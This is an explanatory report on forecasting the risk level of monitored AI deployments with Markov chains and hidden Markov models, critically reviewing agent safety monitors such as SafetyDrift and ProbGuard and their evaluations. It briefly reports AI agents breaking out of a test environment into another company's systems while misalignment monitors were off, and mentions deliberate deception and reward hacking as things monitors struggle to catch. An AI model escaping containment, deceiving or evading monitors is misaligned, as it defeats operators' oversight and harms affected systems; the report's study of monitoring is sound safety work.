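# Forecasting changes in the risk level of a monitored AI deployment

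## What is forecast: the risk level, its hidden state and the monitoring signals

Running an AI system produces records, including activity logs, flags from automated checks, verdicts from human reviewers and incident reports. Forecasting a change in the system's risk level means using those records to estimate how likely it is to become more or less dangerous within a stated time, such as the next seven days. A *monitored deployment* is any AI system in use whose operator logs its activity and scores or reviews at least part of that activity. It may be a customer-service chatbot or an agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself with tools such as email or a code editor.

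The mathematics dates from the early twentieth century, when Andrey Markov studied what are now called Markov chains. Engineers and economists later built hidden Markov models and regime-switching models on them, for uses such as speech recognition and dating recessions. The use of these models on AI deployments is recent and rare. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents nascent, whereas epidemiology, aviation and cybersecurity already forecast their incidents routinely. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes monitoring as similarly immature in its methods and even its vocabulary.

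### Risk level and exposure

The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A forecast needs a number, so someone has to say how the two combine. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposed method for estimating AI risk continually, take the usual route and multiply. They consider every possible outcome over a stated period, weight the harm of each by its probability, and add up:

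$$R = \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,p(\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is one possible outcome, $p(\omega)$ is its probability and $L(\omega)$ is the size of the harm. The value of $R$ depends on the deployment as well as the model, so the same model has a different $R$ when it summarises public web pages than when it has access to a bank's payment system.

The *risk level* is this expected harm per unit of use. If one session in 1,000 leaks a customer record and a leak costs \$500, the risk level is 50 cents per session. The amount of use is the *exposure*, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The natural unit of use is a session for a chatbot and a mile for a self-driving car.

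Because the risk level is harm divided by exposure, it can fall while total harm grows. Mengesha and colleagues therefore consider both. They call a harm "mitigating" when exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, and "concentrating" when fewer people face the hazard but those who do fare worse. An average also hides whether harm comes from frequent small losses or rare large ones. Fifty cents per session could mean a fifty-cent loss every time or a one-in-a-million chance of a \$500,000 loss. In the second case, an operator with 10,000 sessions a day would wait about a hundred days, on average, for the first loss. Operators get plenty of evidence about frequent small harms but almost none about rare large ones until one occurs.

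### Why a rise in flags is ambiguous

A *monitoring signal* is anything an operator observes that bears on the risk level: flags, reviewer verdicts, incident counts. Suppose a support chatbot handles 20,000 sessions in a week, 20 of which contain a harmful act. The monitor flags 16 of those correctly and 84 harmless sessions by mistake, which makes 100 flags. The next week there are 200. The severity of a harmful act has not changed. Three explanations fit (the numbers are invented):

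| | Sessions | Harmful sessions | Correct flags | False flags | Total flags | Harmful per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 20,000 | 20 | 16 | 84 | 100 | 10 |
| Second week, more use | 40,000 | 40 | 32 | 168 | 200 | 10 |
| Second week, stricter monitor | 20,000 | 20 | 18 | 182 | 200 | 10 |
| Second week, greater risk | 20,000 | 145 | 116 | 84 | 200 | about 73 |

In each of the three cases, the risk level is either unchanged or about seven times as high, but it has not doubled in any of them. The increase is so large where it occurs because most flags in the first week were false alarms and only the number of correct flags grew. An operator can distinguish these cases using the session count and the date of the last change to the monitor, but not from the flags alone.

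Public incident counts have the same defect on a larger scale. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. An automated count gave 2 cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. This rise far exceeds any real increase in danger from chatbots. Only six of the twelve matching entries for 2025 concern individual people. Three others are reports of safety tests, and three are composite entries, one of which rests on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how many systems are in use and how often people report what goes wrong.

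An absence of flags is also ambiguous, because the monitors may have been off. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the software platform Hugging Face. Diario TI (2026) reported that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in the internal evaluations where the incident began. Those monitors would therefore have raised no flags, whatever the agents did.

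NDTV Profit reported that by late October 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its agents' reasoning, tool use and actions, first with automated screening, then with review by AI models, and with human responders for serious cases. Cases flagged in outside customers' use do not routinely reach OpenAI's own reviewers. Most enterprises are well behind this. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that full logs cost too much to keep and process, that the data are held by several companies that do not share them, and that human reviewers already get more alerts than they can judge. Rao and colleagues add that operators still struggle to detect gradual drift in behaviour and deliberate deception.

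### Hidden states and regimes

Models in this field include a *hidden state* between the risk level and the signals. This is the condition of the deployment that drives the signals, and nobody observes it directly. For example, a software update may have made the agent more likely to mishandle file permissions, or a group of users may have found a way around its refusals. A *regime* is a hidden state that lasts for many time steps and has its own rate of flags or incidents.

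The extra layer is meant to separate noise from change. The number of flags varies from day to day even when nothing has happened to the deployment, and a forecast that followed every rise and fall would be useless. Banerjee and Raju build this separation into their model, with one fast-moving state for ordinary interaction between the system and its surroundings, and slow-moving states for the risk that comes from its data, hardware and model. Abraham and colleagues similarly treat incident counts for whole categories of harm as a noisy signal of which of six phases each category is in. The phases are borrowed from epidemiology and run from no evidence of any occurrence, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control.

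Each state has its own risk level. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is harmful on an ordinary day and 5 in 10,000 are harmful on an elevated day. We can then convert a forecast of the state into a forecast of the risk level by averaging the two rates, weighted by the probability of each state.

### Three time scales

How long is a time step? The answer changes both the model and the evidence for it.

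Within one agent run, a step is a single action. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, recorded 357 runs of an agent on simulated office and programming tasks, each lasting between 2 and 25 steps. At this scale, an analyst can determine much of the state from the log, which records the files the agent has opened and the tools it has used. Anyone with a simulator can also generate more data.

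Within one deployment, the natural time step is a day, and the state really is hidden. This scale probably matters most to an operator deciding whether to tighten permissions this week. It also has the least public data, because operators own the logs.

For a class of systems, such as all self-driving cars, the time step is a month. Abraham and colleagues had 75 media-reported incidents over 128 months, and 57% of those months had none. The average report arrived 170 days after the event, so when an analyst estimates the current state of the class, the record for the last half-year is still incomplete.

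Results at one time scale do not carry over to another. A model that predicts an agent's next few actions well may be useless for predicting what happens next week, by which time thousands of other runs will have started and finished.

### The Markov chain and the h-step forecast

A *Markov chain* is a system that moves between a fixed set of states, one move per time step. The *Markov assumption* is that the probability of each move depends only on the current state, not on earlier ones. The *transition matrix* $P$ lists these probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each state one step later. Every row therefore sums to 1, and the diagonal entries give the probability of staying in each state.

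Take a deployment with two states, ordinary and elevated, and a step of one day. From ordinary it moves to elevated with probability 0.02, and from elevated back to ordinary with probability 0.10:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.98 & 0.02 \\ 0.10 & 0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

These values imply that an ordinary spell lasts 50 days on average and an elevated one 10. An elevated spell that has lasted a month is as likely to end tomorrow as one that began this morning, because the chain's transition probabilities don't depend on how long a spell has lasted.

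Now suppose that today is certainly ordinary. There are two ways to be in the elevated state on day 2. The deployment can stay ordinary for a day and then cross over, with probability 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, or cross over at once and stay there, with probability 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.0180. Together that makes 3.76%. Adding up the products over all the routes is what multiplying the matrix by itself does, so the forecast for a *horizon* of $h$ steps is the matrix raised to the power $h$. For a week:

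$$P^7 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.901 & 0.099 \\ 0.493 & 0.507 \end{pmatrix}$$

The chance of being in the elevated state on day 7 is about 9.9%. With the rates assumed above, the expected number of harmful sessions on that day is 0.901 × 1 + 0.099 × 5, or about 1.4 per 10,000.

For two states there is also a closed formula. Starting from ordinary, the chance of the elevated state on day $h$ is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.10}\left(1-0.88^{h}\right)$$

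where 0.88 is 1 − 0.02 − 0.10. As $h$ grows, $0.88^h$ shrinks towards zero and the forecast settles at one sixth, the share of days that the deployment spends in the elevated state in the long run. By day 30 the forecast is 16.3% from an ordinary start and 18.5% from an elevated one. Knowing today's state is worth a lot for next week and very little for next month.

In practice nobody is certain about today. If the signals so far put the chance that today is elevated at 30%, the day-7 forecast is the mixture 0.70 × 9.9% + 0.30 × 50.7%, about 22%. (Getting that 30% from the signals is the job of a hidden Markov model.)

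A transition probability can't be interpreted without its time step. Abraham and colleagues illustrate their own matrix with a made-up harm that has a 65% chance of remaining in the "rare" phase over the forecast period. The 0.98 figure is daily, so although it looks much more stable, the chance of 30 ordinary days in a row is only 55%.

### Four tasks that look alike

"Predicting AI risk" can refer to any of four tasks, and a method that does one well may be no use for another.

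*Detecting that harm has happened* means quickly noticing harm such as a leaked file or a fraudulent payment. Automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Even perfect detection would not show whether more harm is coming.

*Estimating the present state*, also called *filtering*, means working out which regime the deployment is in today from the signals up to now. Dixon's *Belief at Risk* (2026) does this for an AI agent that manages an investment portfolio. A language model produces noisy assessments of the current market regime, and a Bayesian filter turns them into steadier probabilities. The companion paper, *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), treats errors in this estimate as a source of failure separate from forecasting errors, because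 every later forecast depends on the estimate. In the two-state deployment, if the operator believes that today is ordinary when it is in fact elevated, the forecast for day 7 is 9.9% instead of 50.7%, even though the transition matrix is correct.

*Forecasting the state at a horizon* asks where the deployment will be on a particular day, which is what $P^h$ gives.

*Forecasting the first entry into a worse state* means estimating the chance that the deployment enters that state at any time up to a given day. The chance of at least one elevated day by day 7 is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13.2%. This is higher than the 9.9% chance of being elevated on day 7 itself because it includes cases in which the deployment becomes elevated and then recovers before day 7. The gap widens with time. At 30 days, the chance of being in the elevated state is 16.3%, while the chance of having entered it at least once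 is 45.5%. The first figure is useful for planning how many reviewers to have on duty that day, and the second for deciding whether to leave the agent unsupervised for a month.

Both numbers can be computed by raising a matrix to the power $h$. For first entry, the analyst first replaces the elevated row of $P$ with (0, 1), so that the deployment never leaves the elevated state once it has entered. A state that is never left is called an *absorbing state*. Some chains have one without this change. Dhodapkar and Pishori predict whether an agent will violate a safety rule within the next few steps, and their chain treats a violation as permanent because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. Being in the violated state at step $h$ is then the same event as having entered it by step $h$, so they can read the probability directly from $P^h$. If a deployment can recover, these events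 differ, and using the unaltered $P^h$ for first entry would give 16% for the month instead of the correct 45%.

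## Markov chains over risk states read from an agent's log

Within a single agent run, an analyst can often determine the current risk state exactly by writing rules that convert the log's entries into a state after every step, so only future states need to be forecast. To do this, the analyst counts how often past runs moved from each state to each other state, divides each count by its row total to get the transition matrix, and takes powers of the matrix as before.

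Two research groups have tried this on simulated agents, and both report very high detection rates. Simple baselines account for much of that success.

### Turning a log into a risk state

Dhodapkar and Pishori track three things about a run. *Data exposure* is the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on a five-point scale from nothing to credentials such as passwords. *Tool escalation* is the most powerful kind of tool it has used, from reading files, to writing files, to running code, to network access. *Reversibility* is whether someone could undo the agent's actions fully, partly or not at all. These scales give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Twelve rules, applied in order, assign each combination to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

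Suppose an office agent is asked to summarise customer feedback and send the summary to the team. It reads customer emails, which count as sensitive data, so the rules rate the run as mild. It saves notes to a working file, and the run stays at mild. When it sends the summary, the run combines sensitive data, network access and an irreversible action, and the rules class that combination as a violation. A checker that looked at each step separately would probably have approved every step.

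An agent that repairs a server might read a password file, which makes the run elevated, and run some commands, which makes it critical. The run may well stay at critical until the job is done, because the job never requires the agent to send anything out. Runs therefore don't always move from mild through critical to violated, and the office agent's run skipped critical.

Data exposure and tool escalation can only go up, since an agent that has read a password can't unread it. This helps with the Markov assumption, because any part of the past that bears on the future has to be stored in the current state, and a running maximum is a cheap way to store it. (It doesn't store everything: a statistical test by Dhodapkar and Pishori rejects the Markov assumption for their own data.)

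The 357 runs come from 40 scenarios, ten in each of four categories: data handling, research and communication, system administration, and code debugging. The agent, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet, ran each scenario five to ten times. The rules labelled 85% of the steps. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, labelled the remaining 15%, where the rules did not cover the tool or file.

### The five-step forecast

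Dividing up the 2,375 transitions in 285 training runs gave this matrix, with rounded entries:

| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a run starts in the mild state, after one step it has a 74% chance of still being mild, a 13% chance of being elevated and a 13% chance of having violated. On the second step, 13% of the mild runs and 7% of the elevated runs violate, which adds 9.6 and 0.9 percentage points and brings the total to 23.5%. Repeating the calculation gives 32.2% after three steps, 39.3% after four and 45.4% after five. Dhodapkar and Pishori give 46.3% after five steps, and rounding in the printed matrix probably explains the difference.

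The largest entry in every row is on the diagonal, so the most likely risk level at the next step is always the current one, which is also the persistence forecast. Anything useful the chain adds to that forecast must come from the off-diagonal entries and how they accumulate over several steps.

Those smaller entries are also the least certain. The 7% chance of moving from critical to violated has a 95% interval of 5% to 10%, which puts the chance over five steps between 23% and 41%. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the usual interval formula assumes that transitions are independent, and these come from 40 scenarios that the agent repeated about nine times each.

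### Why mild looks more dangerous than critical

The same matrix gives a five-step violation probability of 30.4% from the critical level (29.5% in the original). So a run at the mild level seems to be in more danger than one at the critical level, which means there is an error in the labels or the matrix.

The culprit is pooling. The matrix mixes four kinds of task, and the mix is different at each level. Communication tasks supply a disproportionate share of the mild steps, and every one of the communication runs ended in a violation. Critical steps come from all four categories, including server repairs that end harmlessly. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate matrix to each category, the differences were enormous:

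| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67%, depending on the state |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | under 5% from any state |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | under 5% from any state |

They report that within each category the higher levels do carry the higher probabilities, as one would expect.

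As a rough conversion, a constant 32% chance of violation per step gives about an 85% chance over five steps, and a constant 1% gives about 5%. The pooled matrix's 13% for a mild run is therefore much too low for an agent writing to clients and much too high for one fixing a bug.

A pooled chain also misestimates risk as a run gets longer. If a run has stayed at critical for ten steps without a violation, it is most likely a server repair, and its risk is lower than it was at the start. The chain can't account for this because it doesn't track how long a run has been in a state.

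### Where a run ends

The abstract of the same paper contains an alarming claim, that every agent will eventually violate safety if it runs unsupervised. The claim follows from a standard calculation for chains with an absorbing state. Call the other states *transient*, and let $Q$ be the part of the matrix that covers moves among them. The entries of $Q^k$ are the probabilities of being in each transient state after $k$ steps. Adding them up over all $k$ gives the expected number of steps that a run spends in each one:

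$$N = I + Q + Q^2 + \dots = (I-Q)^{-1}$$

$N$ is the *fundamental matrix*, and each row sums to the expected number of steps before absorption. Starting from critical, the sum reduces to 1/(1 − 0.93), or about 14 steps. It is 11 steps from mild and 14 from safe. The average run in the data lasted 8.3 steps.

Let $R$ be the part of the matrix that covers moves from transient states into absorbing ones. The product $NR$ gives the probability of ending up in each absorbing state. This chain has only one, so the probability is 1 from every transient state. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to data exposure and tool escalation never decreasing. The more basic reason is that a violation is the only ending in the chain. There is no state for "task finished", so a run that ends safely drops out of the data.

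They caution that the result applies to agents that operate indefinitely, whereas real agents finish their tasks and stop. They therefore recommend looking at the probability within the expected length of the task. This also needs care, because the five-step figure assumes that the run will last another five steps.

Adding the missing ending, safe completion, fixes the problem. TraceToChain, the pipeline in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), fits a chain with two absorbing states, success and failure. If a critical run has an invented 10% chance per step of finishing safely, alongside its 7% chance of violation, then 7 of every 17 runs that end do so in violation. The eventual probability of violation falls from 100% to 41%, and the five-step probability falls from 30% to 25%.

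Some runs stop before they reach success or failure, perhaps because they hit a time limit. TraceToChain counts the moves such a run made but records no outcome for it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* warns that this makes the estimated exit probabilities conservative if many runs stop early, although fewer than 10% did in its case study.

The pipeline also needs no hand-written rules. It converts each step into a list of features, such as the tool type and any error code, and groups similar steps automatically. This saves work, but the groups reflect similar behaviour and needn't correspond to levels of danger. In a test on seven sets of traces from controlled simulations, the researchers fitted a chain to half of each set and used it to predict what share of runs in the other half would have succeeded by each step. The largest error was 5.3 percentage points. The fitting procedure therefore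 works on data that suit it, but the researchers left raw runs from the standard agent benchmarks for future work, so it is still unclear whether real agents produce such data.

### How much of the monitor's accuracy comes from the task category

Dhodapkar and Pishori used their category matrices to build a monitor. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the monitor determines the state that would result, looks up the five-step violation probability for that state and task category, and intervenes if the probability exceeds a threshold. The lookup takes less than a microsecond, while querying a language model to judge the action takes more than half a second.

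They tested it on 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation. One competing method flagged certain tools by name, and another asked Claude Haiku to judge each step, either alone or with the three most recent actions as context. The last row of the table is not from the paper.

| Method | Violating runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag certain tools | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Language model judges each step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
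| Language model, with three recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Markov chain for each category | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Flag every data-handling and communication run | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The last row is an inference from the published counts. Dhodapkar and Pishori set aside about 20% of the runs for testing and kept the proportions of categories and violations the same. The test set would therefore contain 20 communication runs, all violating, and 20 data-handling runs, of which 16 are violating and 4 are safe. These account for 36 of the 38 violating test runs, so the other 2 and the remaining 30 safe runs must come from the technical categories. A rule that flags every data-handling and communication run, regardless of what the agent does, therefore catches 36 of 38 violating runs (94.7%) and wrongly flags 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%).

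This is probably not a coincidence, given the monitor's own probabilities. The best results came from thresholds of around 0.4 to 0.5. At those thresholds, the monitor can't flag technical tasks, which never get above 5%, and always flags data-handling tasks, which are above 50% in every state. Dhodapkar and Pishori also built a version that takes the previous state into account as well as the current one. Its scores were identical, as they would be if the task category alone determined what was flagged. The published tables don't list individual runs, so the match is an inference, but no other explanation is apparent.

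The comparison with the other methods was also uneven. The monitor received the task category, but nothing in the description of the tool filter or the language-model judges suggests that they did. A judge told that "runs of this type have always ended in a violation" might have done much better.

The chain could still help with timing. A rule based on category alone raises the alarm before the agent has done anything, whereas the monitor's warnings came 3.7 steps before the violation on average, which would let the agent finish the harmless part of its work. But the monitor typically raised its alarm when the run reached the mild state. A simple rule that warns when a run in either of these two categories leaves the safe state would probably have given much the same warning time, though nobody has published that comparison.

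Another problem is that the test set was split off by run. Each scenario had up to ten runs, so the monitor was almost certainly tested on scenarios that also appeared in its training data. The outcome may depend heavily on the scenario. In data handling, 80% of all runs ended in a violation, and in a smaller comparison on half of the scenarios, the rate was 60% for both Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Those are exactly the rates one would see if eight of the ten scenarios always led to a violation and two never did. If so, the test provides very little evidence about how the monitor would perform on a task it has never encountered.

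Finally, the same rules define both the states and the violations. They count a safety violation whenever an agent reads sensitive data and then sends an email, whatever the email contains. Communication tasks usually require the agent to send something, so the 100% violation rate may largely reflect agents doing as they were told. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that an agent gets the same label whether it removed the customer details or leaked them, and that this may inflate the rate for communication tasks. The chain forecasts a tool call, and nobody has checked how often that call did harm.

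### The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state

In *Pro2Guard* (renamed ProbGuard in a later version), Wang and Sun (2025) built a similar monitor for simulated household robots and self-driving cars. Its states come from *predicates*, which are yes-or-no statements about the world. For a kitchen robot, these might be "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Two predicates give four states, and the one in which both are true is unsafe. A fifth state marks the end of the task.

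The monitor computes the probability of *ever* reaching the unsafe state before the task ends, with no fixed horizon. Call this probability $x_i$ for a run in state $i$. It equals 1 in the unsafe state and 0 once the task is over, and everywhere else it is the average over the possible next states:

$$x_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j$$

In the microwave example, solving these equations gives a probability of reaching the dangerous state of 0.04 at the start and 0.34 once the fork is inside. With a threshold of 0.05, the monitor first intervenes when the robot puts the fork in, two steps before the dangerous state. The probabilities don't all equal 1 because the chain can also end without reaching that state.

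Rare moves cause trouble for any matrix that an analyst builds from counts. If no past run ever went from a certain state to the unsafe one, the estimated probability is zero, and the monitor will treat the move as impossible. Wang and Sun use *Laplace smoothing*, which adds a small constant $\alpha$ to the count $C_{ij}$ of every move that could physically happen:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}+\alpha}{\sum_k (C_{ik}+\alpha)}$$

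The sum runs over the possible moves only. Suppose a state has three possible successors, one of them unsafe but never observed, and $\alpha$ is 1. After 50 observed moves from that state, the estimated chance of moving to the unsafe one is 1/53, or about 2%. After only two, it is 1/5. So we can't tell from a high risk estimate alone whether a state is dangerous or has just rarely been observed.

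Wang and Sun fit a separate chain for every task or environment. This avoids the pooling problem that put the mild state above the critical state, but it requires data for each new task.

### How many transitions are enough

There is a formula for how much data a chain needs. Let $n$ be the number of observed moves out of a state, $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable error in a transition probability, and $\delta'$ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Let $\hat p$ be the observed share of whichever move is closest to one half. The requirement is

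$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\delta'}\right)\left[\frac14-\left(\left|\tfrac12-\hat p\right|-\tfrac23\varepsilon\right)^2\right]$$

Without the small correction $\tfrac23\varepsilon$, the square bracket would equal $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. Moves that happen about half the time are the hardest to pin down, which is why the formula looks at the share closest to one half. (The 2025 version of the formula prints the share furthest from one half, but its worked example and the later version both use the closest.)

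In the example by Wang and Sun, a chain has ten states and the analyst wants errors of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence overall, so $\delta'$ is 0.01/10 = 0.001. One state has 400 observed moves, and its most common move accounts for 20% of them. The formula requires about 1,087 moves, so the analyst has to keep sampling.

The requirement applies to every state, and runs usually visit the states just before a disaster least often. If one run in a hundred passes through such a state, and only once, then 1,087 observations of it would take more than 100,000 runs. An error of 0.05 is also larger than the risk at the start of the microwave example, which was 0.04.

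At the same accuracy and confidence, the formula requires roughly 4,000 transitions in total over the four transient states of Dhodapkar and Pishori's matrix. They had 2,375. They consider about 200 runs enough for the five-level matrix, because the accuracy of next-step predictions levels off at around that point. This is a weak test of whether the small probabilities are right, because the best next-step guess in the pooled matrix is always "no change".

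The later ProbGuard version sets a stricter data requirement because small errors in individual transition probabilities can add up to a larger error in the estimated chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. A *conditioning number* bounds how much larger that error can be. If the number is 3, the amount of data needed rises more than tenfold. ProbGuard's evaluation used only 30 traces per scenario.

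### What stopping the agent costs

The household experiments measured how often the robot reached an unsafe state and how often it completed its task. Wang and Sun compared their monitor with AgentSpec, an earlier system that enforces fixed rules. When their monitor raised an alarm, it either stopped the run or prompted the agent to reflect and choose again. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how many runs would have been unsafe if someone had cancelled runs at random until the completion rate fell to the same level.

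| Method | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs under random cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | 40.6% |
| AgentSpec | 19.79% | 59.38% | 40.6% |
| Stop if risk exceeds 0.1 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |
| Stop if risk exceeds 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.2% |
| Stop if risk exceeds 0.7 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| Reflect if risk exceeds 0.1 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |

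The monitor cut unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60%, but completed tasks also fell from 59.38% to 10.42%, so most of the safety gain came from robots doing nothing. Random cancellation would have left 7.1% of runs unsafe, so the monitor's risk estimates contain some information. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, however, AgentSpec was better on both measures.

Asking the agent to reflect looks like the most promising option. It prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs with a much smaller loss of task completion. With this method, the robot completed 47.74% of all tasks. The abstract reports 80.4%, which is a share of the tasks that the robot completed without any monitor.

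The driving results look even stronger at first. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor predicted the collision or traffic violation in all seven scenarios, between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead. The third scenario, a left turn across oncoming traffic, shows why this means little. Wang and Sun list the estimated collision probability for three situations during the turn:

- 47.15% when the car is almost stationary and nothing with priority is ahead
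- 41.58% when it is moving and nothing with priority is ahead
- 56.78% when it is moving and a vehicle with priority is ahead

All three are above 0.3, so the alarm sounds in each of them, even when the car is barely moving on a clear road. The list is missing at least one riskier state, because an alarm with a threshold of 0.7 also sounded 0.35 seconds before the collision. An alarm that is always on will precede every collision, and starting the recording earlier will lengthen its warning time.

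To judge such a monitor, one needs to know how often it raises the alarm on runs that end safely. The 2025 version does not report this for driving, but the later one does. It states the threshold the other way round, as a minimum probability of staying safe, so its 0.7 corresponds to a risk of 0.3. After conversion, the two sets of results line up like this:

| Alarm if risk exceeds | Scenarios predicted (2025 version) | False alarms on safe runs (later version) |
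|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 1 of 7 | 0% |

The columns come from different versions of the study, so the pairing is approximate. Still, the threshold that gave long warning times also raised a false alarm on every safe run, and the one that raised no false alarms missed six of the seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor separated some safe runs from unsafe ones, but the warning time fell from 23.87 seconds to 1.76 in the left-turn scenario and was 0.01 seconds in one of the traffic-law scenarios.

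The risk estimates are high partly because Wang and Sun chose scenarios that tend to produce violations. If a chain is fitted to those runs, every row of its transition matrix will reflect that high base rate. Using the chain for ordinary traffic, where almost every left turn ends safely, would require new transition counts.

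## Hidden Markov models: from monitoring signals to a forecast

An analyst can often read the state of a single agent run from its log, but not the state of a whole deployment. A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) keeps the Markov chain and links each state to the signals it tends to produce. The operator can then estimate the state from the signals and use that estimate to make a forecast.

### From an alarm to a belief

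An HMM has three parts. The transition matrix is the same as before. The *signal probabilities* give the chance of each possible signal in each state. The *starting belief* is the probability of each state before any signal arrives.

The two-state deployment from earlier becomes elevated with probability 0.02 a day and recovers with probability 0.10. Suppose the operator reduces each day's flags to a yes-or-no alarm, which goes off on 5% of ordinary days and 40% of elevated ones. This discards the number of flags and sessions, which count models with exposure use. The operator can use the long-run share of elevated days, 16.7%, as a starting belief.

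The 40% is the chance of an alarm on an elevated day. People easily confuse this with the chance that a day with an alarm is elevated when a monitor produces a score that looks like a probability. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) makes a similar point about signals from inside a language model. It treats a sign of "reward hacking", or gaming the way a task is scored, as a description of the agent's state, which must be combined with the agent's situation to get the chance of a risky next action.

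Every day the operator updates the belief in two steps. Write $b_{t-1}(i)$ for yesterday's probability of state $i$. The *predict* step moves it forward one day with the transition matrix:

$$\tilde b_t(j) = \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,P_{ij}$$

The *update* step applies Bayes' rule to today's signal $y_t$. It multiplies the probability of each state by the chance $g_j(y_t)$ of seeing that signal in that state, then rescales so that the results sum to 1:

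$$b_t(j) = \frac{g_j(y_t)\,\tilde b_t(j)}{\sum_k g_k(y_t)\,\tilde b_t(k)}$$

Lawrence Rabiner's 1989 tutorial for speech engineers, the classic introduction to HMMs, presents essentially the same calculation as the "forward" procedure.

In the example, an alarm is 0.40/0.05 = 8 times as likely on an elevated day as on an ordinary one, so it multiplies the odds by 8. The starting odds are 1 to 5. After one alarm they are 8 to 5, which is a probability of 61.5%. Overnight the deployment may recover, so the predicted probability for the next morning is 0.615 × 0.90 + 0.385 × 0.02, or 56.2%. A second alarm raises that to 91.1%. Three quiet days then bring it down again:

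| Day | Signal | Probability of elevated before the signal | After the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm | 16.7% | 61.5% |
| 2 | Alarm | 56.2% | 91.1% |
| 3 | Quiet | 82.2% | 74.4% |
| 4 | Quiet | 67.5% | 56.7% |
| 5 | Quiet | 51.9% | 40.6% |

A quiet day is much weaker evidence than an alarm. It multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, so it takes four or five quiet days to offset one alarm. About 13% of elevated spells end before any alarm goes off.

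The probability of the elevated state after an alarm also depends on what came before it. After a long quiet spell the probability settles at 3.0%, and it can't go lower because there is a 2% chance of onset every day. One alarm then raises it only to 28%, and a second the next day raises it to 74%. An operator who tightens permissions at 50% would act on the first alarm in a deployment with no track record, but would wait for the second in one that has been quiet for months.

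These calculations treat two alarms as two separate pieces of evidence, because a basic HMM assumes that signals on different days are independent given the state. If one customer's unusual but harmless workload set off both alarms, the 91.1% estimate is too high.

### Filtering, smoothing and the most likely path

The recursion above is called filtering because it uses only the signals up to today. *Smoothing* also uses later signals to revise the estimate for a past day. Suppose the first three days bring an alarm, a quiet day and another alarm. On the quiet day, filtering gives a 45% chance that the deployment is elevated. After the second alarm, smoothing raises the estimate for the quiet day to 84%, because an ordinary day between two alarms is unlikely.

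Smoothing is useful in an incident review for estimating when the trouble began. It is not a valid way to test forecasts, because smoothed probabilities plotted against past incidents make the model appear to detect shifts earlier than anyone could have known of them.

The *Viterbi algorithm* instead finds the single most likely sequence of states, which doesn't show how uncertain each state is. If a record begins with a quiet day, an alarm and another quiet day, the most likely sequence is ordinary on all three days, but smoothing still gives a 42% chance that the deployment was in the elevated state on the day of the alarm. Harm estimates should therefore use the smoothed probabilities rather than the most likely sequence.

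### Why forecasts fade

To forecast, the operator repeats the predict step without any updates. If $b_h$ is the probability of the elevated state $h$ days ahead, then one more day gives

$$b_{h+1} = 0.02\,(1-b_h) + 0.90\,b_h = 0.02 + 0.88\,b_h$$

The long-run share $\pi$ is the value that this step leaves unchanged, so $\pi = 0.02 + 0.88\,\pi$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$b_{h+1} - \pi = 0.88\,(b_h - \pi)$$

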